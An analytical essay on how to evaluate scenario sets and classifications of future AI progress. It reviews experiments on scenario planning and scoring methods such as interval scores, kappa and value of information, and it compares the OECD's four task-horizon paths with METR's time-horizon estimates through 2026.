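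The third experiment tested framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, officials might approve a programme that "protects 90% of hospitals" but reject one that "leaves 10% of hospitals exposed". Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias and improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools. However, Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated their own decisions, and people may think they have decided well because they enjoyed the exercise or worked hard at it.

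### Real experts and real investments

Phadnis and colleagues ran experiments with experts instead of students. They held one-day workshops at three US transport agencies that were considering investments such as highways, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Participants came from shipping companies, government and other organisations. Each read one scenario, discussed it with others who had read the same one, and voted on which investments would be useful in it. They then saw the other scenarios and compared results. The researchers asked for recommendations before the workshop and at the end, and at two of the agencies they also asked after the first scenario.

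The workshops changed many of the experts' judgements without making them more or less confident on average. At an ocean port that was considering 15 investments, experts changed 70% of their judgements, but their average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% afterwards. At a state transport department, experts changed 55% of their judgements, again with no clear shift in confidence.

After the first scenario, experts tended to favour investments that suited it. Among the judgements that changed at the port, 47% became more favourable to the investment, compared with 63% for investments that the group had voted useful in its scenario. The comparison is partly circular, because the same experts cast the votes and made the judgements. It still gives some reason to worry about an official who reads only one AI scenario, such as *AI 2027*, before setting a budget. Experts who had been certain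 beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements after one scenario, compared with 71% for the whole group.

At the third agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure. The four options ranged from building specific projects to setting aside money for a kind of infrastructure, such as ports or border crossings. The least flexible option received 65% of the recommendations before the workshop and 50% afterwards. The combined share for the two most flexible options rose from 20% to 34%.

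In the cyber-defence example, this would be a shift towards hedging. Hedging is a good choice across a wide range of probabilities, but if rapid progress were 60% likely, it would lose about 29 billion, compared with about 23 billion for committing. The researchers didn't test whether the more flexible investments turned out better. They also had no control group, so a day of discussion with knowledgeable colleagues might have produced the same shift without scenarios.

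A laboratory study, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, comes closer to measuring results. Participants played a multi-round business game in which they had to change strategy to succeed. Those who analysed several scenarios were more likely to abandon a strategy that had stopped working, partly because they came to believe in a new one. The effect depended on their earlier performance. Because the game rewarded change, it couldn't show whether scenarios also lead people to abandon strategies they should keep. Tetlock's finding that stories of change gain the most probability suggests that they might.

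### Decisions with and without scenarios

Few experiments compare the quality of people's decisions with and without scenarios. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental to judgmental demand*, ran one with 68 business students in Turkey. The students saw 20 weeks of past demand for each of six phones and tablets. They forecast the next week's demand and decided how many of each product to make, up to a total of 750. One group saw only the past figures. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language.

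Past demand varied at random around an average of 125 units, so 125 was the best forecast for every product. The students who had scenarios made worse forecasts and worse production plans:

| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Average share of demand-meeting chances achieved | Expected sales (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 44.9% | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 42.2% | 628 |
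| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 42.6% | 643 |

The middle column gives the chance that production would cover demand, averaged over the six products. The best plan for maximizing sales would have sold 696 units. Forecasting software, using the same past figures, had an average error of only 10.7. When Goodwin and colleagues put the software's forecasts into the students' production plans and adjusted each plan to use the full capacity of 750, the groups no longer differed significantly. Students in all three groups were about equally likely to leave capacity unused, so the scenarios probably harmed the plans by making the students' forecasts worse.

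The scenarios made forecasts worse by strengthening people's tendency to treat the latest movement in a random series as the start of a trend. When the last week's demand was 10 units above average, students without scenarios forecast about 11 units too many, and students with scenarios about 15. The students with scenarios had read one hopeful and one gloomy scenario, but they seem to have believed whichever agreed with the latest figure. An AI planner who reads a fast and a slow scenario just after an impressive new model comes out could easily make the same mistake.

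The scenarios didn't make the students less overconfident either. Yet the students rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in making forecasts, which is a good reason to distrust studies that ask people to judge their own decisions.

This experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage, because demand was random and the stories contained no useful information about it. A good AI scenario might describe a real cause of faster progress, such as AI that automates research. The students were also planning for the next week, for which past figures are a much better guide than they would be for 2035. And every group had to make a numerical forecast, so the experiment compared forecasts alone with forecasts plus scenarios, and didn't test scenarios alone.

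The evidence for probabilities has a similar gap. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% over a control group, in tournaments that ran for four years. This evidence is stronger than any from the scenario studies, but it concerns the accuracy of forecasts, not the quality of decisions. A better forecast improves a decision only if it moves the probability across a threshold at which someone would act differently. In the cyber-defence example, correcting the chance of rapid progress from 15% to 20% would change nothing, while correcting it from 35% to 50% would change the whole programme.

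None of these experiments compared planners given probabilities with planners given scenarios for the same long-range decision, and none tested phase classifications. In a 2001 study, Phelps and colleagues found that companies using scenario planning grew faster and made higher profits, but successful companies may have more time and money for planning. A business game like the one in *Overcoming strategic persistence* would be a fairer test. Researchers could randomly assign players to receive probabilities, scenarios, a phase scale or a combination, and include some rounds in which the best choice is to change nothing.

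## How to score a classification that makes no prediction

Until someone runs such an experiment, planners need other ways to tell a good classification from a bad one, because they can't wait and mark it right or wrong. For example, the OECD called four AI futures plausible. If none of them happens, the team can reply that plausible futures often don't happen. A critic could also dismiss a match by arguing that four such different futures were bound to include something close to the truth.

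Even a team's use of the word "plausible" can be checked, but only over many futures. Suppose a team calls a future plausible only if it has at least a 5% chance. If 60 unrelated futures all meet that standard, the chance that none comes true is less than 5% (0.95⁶⁰), so a team with 60 misses is probably using the word too loosely. Few teams write that many scenarios on unrelated subjects. A planner with one set of scenarios about AI in 2030 has to judge it in other ways, some of which work before then.

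### Did the outcome fall inside the set?

The simplest test is coverage, meaning whether the actual outcome falls within the range the set describes. Coverage means little unless the width of the range is also considered, because a set that ran from no further progress to superintelligence would cover almost every outcome but wouldn't help anyone choose a budget.

Statisticians combine the two in an interval score. For a range that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α,

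Interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed the range

A lower score is better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each unit of miss adds as much to the score as ten units of width. With AI time horizons, a natural unit is one doubling. Suppose one set spans 3 doublings and another spans 8. If the outcome falls inside both, they score 3 and 8. If it falls one doubling above the narrow set but inside the wide one, the narrow set scores 13 and the wide one still scores 8. Scenario writers rarely state α, so the reader has to choose it, but any two sets can be compared fairly if the reader uses the same α for both.

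Whether an outcome counts as covered also depends on what the reader cares about. Abdelwahed and colleagues, whose program generated the scenarios about wars, also used it on shipping. Starting from January 2021, the program produced three outcomes for the Suez Canal, such as a closed route, diverted ships, or both. The set covered both the blockage of the canal in March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea in December 2023. But the scenarios were about a manufacturer's stock of parts, and they missed the production stops of January 2024. A shipping company would therefore count the set as a success, but a factory owner would not.

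### Coverage and density in scenario discovery

In robust decision making, analysts simulate thousands of futures and search for conditions that a plan's failures share. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert proposed measures for judging the resulting scenarios in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010). They use "coverage" in a different sense, for the share of all the plan's failures that a scenario captures. Density is the share of futures within the scenario in which the plan fails:

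coverage = failures inside the scenario / all failures

density = failures inside the scenario / all futures inside the scenario

Take the cyber-defence example, and suppose that hedging fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures. Analysts could describe the failures with looser or tighter conditions:

| Conditions | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's hacking ability doubles in under 8 months; hospitals need over 3 years to replace equipment | 400 | 190 | 95% | 48% |
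| The same, but doubling in under 5 months | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Doubling in under 5 months, over 3 years to replace equipment, and criminals get the best AI within 6 months | 90 | 86 | 43% | 96% |

Tighter conditions usually raise density and lower coverage. An official who wants a warning of nearly every failure should choose the top row, and one who can tolerate few false alarms should choose the bottom row. Bryant and Lempert also want scenarios to have few conditions, because nobody can remember or watch for nine at once. They rerun the search on random samples of the futures to see whether the same conditions turn up.

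Analysts can calculate these measures before any of the futures occurs. But a density of 83% is a share of simulated futures, not the real chance of failure.

### How the Bank of England looks for gaps

Bank of England staff have a method for checking whether a set of scenarios leaves out important risks. Brignone, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Making scenarios add up*, apply it to the Bank's three scenarios of April 2026. They express each scenario as a probability distribution, for example for inflation one year ahead. They then take a reference distribution for the same quantity from somewhere else, such as a survey, and look for the weights that bring a blend of the scenarios closest to it:

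blend(x) = w_A f_A(x) + w_B f_B(x) + w_C f_C(x)

Here x is the inflation rate, each f is one scenario's distribution, and the weights w add up to 1. If no weights bring the blend close to the reference, the set of scenarios has a gap. If two scenarios have nearly the same distribution, the Bank may not need both.

For inflation, the reference came from a survey of UK firms. The blend of scenarios that best matched it had nearly two-thirds of its weight on Scenario B, a third on Scenario C and almost none on Scenario A. This blend spanned 99% of the risks between the survey's 10th and 90th percentiles. Without Scenario C, it spanned only 87–89%.

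For interest rates, the staff took the reference from option prices. Scenarios A and B together spanned only 41% of the risks between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and adding C raised this to 94%. If the Bank had dropped its most severe scenario, it would have left out most of the possible rate rises that worried traders.

Brignone and colleagues conclude that all three scenarios are needed to span the inflation risks. That is hard to accept for this survey because Scenario A gets almost no weight, although it might matter more with another reference. The reported results stop at the 90th percentile, so they don't show whether the set covers rarer disasters. And because the method compares scenarios with expectations, a set can pass even if the firms and the Bank overlook the same risk.

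The staff published the weights in July. They are not official probabilities, and the staff point out that policymakers may weigh the scenarios differently. Still, the weights would have helped readers in April, when they had to guess what the governor meant by "some weight" on Scenario C.

### Can two people agree on the class?

A planner who intends to act when AI progress accelerates has to be able to tell when it does. One test is to give two people the same evidence and see whether they choose the same class. Simple agreement is too generous, because people who guess will sometimes agree. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

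κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts each read 100 files, every one of which describes two years of progress in some technology, and sort them into the OECD's classes. Each analyst puts 50 files in "continues", 30 in "slows", 20 in "accelerates" and none in "stalls". If they had sorted at random in those proportions, they would agree on 38% of the files (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 70%, then

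κ = (0.70 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so these analysts are about halfway between.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one class is very common. If two hunger analysts each put 95% of districts in Phase 2 and the rest in Phase 3, they would agree on 90.5% of districts by chance. Actual agreement of 91% would give a kappa of only about 0.05. For an ordered scale, weighted kappa treats a disagreement of one phase as less serious than one of three phases.

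No one seems to have measured kappa for the main classifications of AI futures, but there are reasons to expect it to be low. When Aaronson answered that a world of cyborgs could belong to three of his five worlds, he was in effect predicting that raters would disagree, which would produce a low kappa. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a later panel's votes to decide which scenario came true, and those votes will mean little if panellists with the same evidence choose differently.

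Evidence about AI research is also hard to share and interpret. In its study of Anthropic, METR reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it. Outsiders who try to classify the pace of research therefore have less evidence than METR, which was itself unsure.

Raters can also disagree because they look at different tests. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It did not find the same acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, but had too little early data to be sure. So one rater could reasonably choose "accelerates" and another "continues".

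### How much the class tells you

People could agree perfectly on a useless classification, such as whether the leading AI company's name begins with a vowel. A useful one should also reduce uncertainty about something the planner cares about. Uncertainty about an outcome can be measured by its entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and p is the probability of each. The information in a classification is the entropy before anyone knows the class, minus the average entropy afterwards.

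Suppose rapid AI progress has a probability of 25%, and unemployment has a 50% chance of passing 10% by 2032 if progress is rapid and a 10% chance if it isn't. The overall chance is then 20%. The entropy is 0.50 without knowing the class. It is 0.69 if progress is rapid and 0.33 if it isn't, which gives a weighted average of 0.42. Knowing the class therefore reduces the entropy by 0.08, or about 17%. A well-calibrated forecaster who learned the class should expect to improve on the logarithmic score by the same 0.08.

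Learning that progress is rapid makes this forecaster less certain about unemployment, since a 50% probability leaves the outcome more uncertain than a 20% probability does. Knowing the class is still informative, because the forecaster becomes more certain in the other three-quarters of cases.

Classifying futures by the speed of AI progress may help little in forecasting economic growth. In the 2026 survey of economists, the median growth forecast was only one percentage point higher under rapid progress than overall, while the typical economist's range was six points wide. If forecasts are spread that widely in every class and roughly follow a bell curve, knowing whether progress is rapid would remove only about 3% of the variance in growth. A finance ministry might learn more from classes based on how many tasks firms hand over to AI.

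### Lines that change no decision

A class can be informative and still have no value to a planner who would do the same thing in every class. The value of a classification is the fall in expected loss when the planner learns the class before choosing. Here is what different distinctions would be worth in the cyber-defence example, in billions, with slow, moderate and rapid progress again at 30%, 50% and 20%:

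| What the planner learns before choosing | Expected loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.5 | 0 |
| Whether progress is slow | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Whether progress is rapid | 14.0 | 4.5 |
| Whether progress is slow, moderate or rapid | 11.5 | 7.0 |
| The same, with "slow" split into "stalls" and "slows" | 11.5 | 7.0 |

The split in the last row adds nothing because waiting is the best option whether progress stalls or slows. A company deciding whether to build another data centre might find the same split very valuable. Whether four is the right number of AI futures therefore depends on who will use them.

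Most of these values depend on the probabilities, so a supporter of classification who refuses to give any can't calculate them. But nobody needs probabilities to show that a distinction has no value for a decision when the same option is best on both sides of it.

The value also disappears if the planner learns the class too late. This would happen to a government that had to sign a contract within a year and relied on the OECD's growth paths to work out which class it was in.

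### Four equal guesses

If a set of classes is a partition, meaning that exactly one of them will occur, forecasters can give each class a probability. Their logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the class that occurs, so lower scores are better. Someone who knows nothing could give each of four classes a probability of 1/4 and would score −ln(1/4), or about 1.39, whichever class occurred. A forecaster's probabilities are worth having only if their average score over many such cases is lower than this.

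Suppose a forecaster gives "slows" 45%, "continues" 35%, and "stalls" and "accelerates" 10% each. The score is 0.80 if progress slows, 1.05 if it continues, and 2.30 if it stalls or accelerates. If the probabilities are right, the average score over many such cases would be 1.19, which is 0.20 better than giving all four outcomes equal probabilities.

The future of AI to 2030 is a single case, which can't establish that improvement. It would take about 33 unrelated cases for the expected gain to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for considering luck an unlikely explanation. Researchers could collect more cases by asking forecasters to classify next year's progress in many unrelated technologies.

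Beating equal guesses is also a low standard, and it depends on how the classes are drawn. Splitting "continues" in two would raise the baseline from ln 4 to ln 5, or 1.61, without anyone learning anything about AI. The climate researchers who weighted emissions scenarios equally had the same problem. A harder test is to beat a forecaster who always expects next year's class to match this year's.

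### The OECD's paths after fifteen months

The OECD's four scenarios include numerical paths for software tasks, so they can be compared with what has happened. However, the annex by Hobbs and colleagues gives two figures for the starting point, which is the length of the longest tasks that AI completed with 50% success. A table gives 137 minutes, while the text beside it gives 217 minutes for GPT-5. METR's figure for GPT-5 is about 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, so "217" looks like a mistake in converting hours to minutes.

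The choice between the table's figure and the one in the text matters most for "Progress Stalls", in which task length doubles once and then stops. The limit is 274 minutes (4.6 hours) using the table's figure and 434 minutes (7.2 hours) using the text's.

METR (2026) gave its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in a January note on the limits of its method. Cotra gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which matches the 12 hours that the UK's scenario report cites for February 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) covers METR's November update and reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

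The table below starts the OECD's paths at 137 minutes in August 2025, when METR published its result for GPT-5, and gives the first doubling seven months. All figures are in hours:

| Date | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | METR's estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 1.8–20.4 |
| February 2026 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 12 | 5.3–66 |
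| March 2026 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | At least 16 | 8.5–55 |
| November 2026 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.2 | About 40 | Not reported |

In November 2025 all four paths were well within METR's interval. By February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper, all four were below it. If 217 minutes were the right starting point, the paths would have reached about 6.5 hours in February, inside the interval, but only 7.2 hours in March, below the interval for Mythos. By November 2026 the estimate was about 3.6 times as high as the fastest path.

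All the paths missed because they barely differ until the first doubling is over. The OECD started every path with a doubling time of seven months and varied how that time might change later. In November 2026 the fastest and slowest paths differed by a factor of 2.4, while METR's interval for Mythos alone spanned a factor of 6.5. With α at 0.2, the OECD's range gets an interval score of about 20 for that month (lower is better). A range from 4.6 to 46 hours would have scored 3.3.

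In 2030 the set will have the opposite fault, because its paths will be so far apart that almost any result will fall between them. The stalled path will still be at 4.6 hours, and the accelerating one will have passed a month, the point at which the OECD stops extrapolating. The OECD will deserve little credit if the result falls in that range.

A rough version of the Bank's test could have revealed the gap early. In January 2026, Cotra's forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year had a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. The fastest OECD path reaches only 12.6 hours by then, so Cotra saw more than an 80% chance of an outcome above all four paths, a month before the OECD published them. The OECD team had used information only up to October 2025, and Cotra is only one specialist. Still, the comparison would have taken minutes and given the team a reason to add a faster path.

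### Could measurement error explain the gap?

METR's estimates are uncertain enough to question. In March, METR (2026) listed the main sources of error in its measurements at the time. Its suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and the choice of tasks could often change a model's horizon by a factor of 2 in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Halving November's 40 hours and then taking off another 35% leaves 13 hours, which is still above the fastest path.

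ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error in human completion times, which would largely cancel out here. If METR overestimated those times for every task, it also overestimated the 137 minutes from which the OECD's paths start. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%. Fithian found an easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, well below every figure in the table.

METR also changed its tasks. It introduced a larger suite in January 2026 and reported that the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026), so that change is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The November update is harder to judge because it adds much longer tasks. Faisal notes that most of their human completion times are estimates, so "about a working week" could be wrong by a lot.

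The growth rate is more reliable. Going from 137 minutes to 40 hours in 15 months takes 4.1 doublings, or one about every 3.6 months. Faisal reports the same doubling time from METR's update. ErnestScribbler's checks barely changed the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its hardest tasks to stronger people, which might change it more. A doubling time of seven months now looks clearly too long for this kind of task.

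### Wrong numbers and unclear categories

The OECD described its projections as illustrative and relied more on expert interviews and published research, so errors in the projections don't discredit the four categories. AI progress could still stall in 2027 and leave the systems of 2030 at the level reached by then. METR's data rule out a stall at 4.6 or 7.2 hours, but not at a month. However, the OECD's description of a stalled 2030, in which the best AI systems closely resemble those of 2025, no longer fits.

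The categories also have a fault that better data wouldn't fix. The doubling time now seems to have fallen from seven months to about 3.6, which doesn't fit neatly into either "continues" or "accelerates". A rater who compares this with the trend since 2019 would say that progress has accelerated, but one who looks only at the past year could say that it is continuing at a new, faster rate.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's study of Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The study doesn't settle whether this is a single jump or the start of continuing acceleration. Classes based on ranges of the doubling time would avoid that question, because a doubling time of 3.6 months would clearly belong in a class for anything below five months.

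Raters could also disagree about what the OECD means by "month". Its annex defines a month as 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which includes nights and weekends. METR measures working time, and a working month is about 160 hours. Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach 160 hours in mid-2027 and 730 hours in early 2028. For about eight months in between, two raters with the same data could disagree about whether AI had reached the level of "Progress Continues".

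The largest problem is that one label covers very different kinds of work. Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated trends for seven kinds of task, with doubling times from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for autonomous driving. Even within software and research, the estimated horizon depends on the measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used company data on tasks that staff had given to AI. At 80% success, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, according to Faisal's summary. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

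Naam obtained those longer estimates by converting scores on a benchmark index into time horizons, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But the difference is too large to ignore, and METR's own results also suggest it. In its November update, METR asked AI models to design tests for its research, and its staff judged none of them good enough. An official protecting power stations from AI-written attacks should probably use the class that fits software tasks. An official who funds retraining for office workers needs to classify work that nobody can check automatically separately, because progress there may belong in a slower class.
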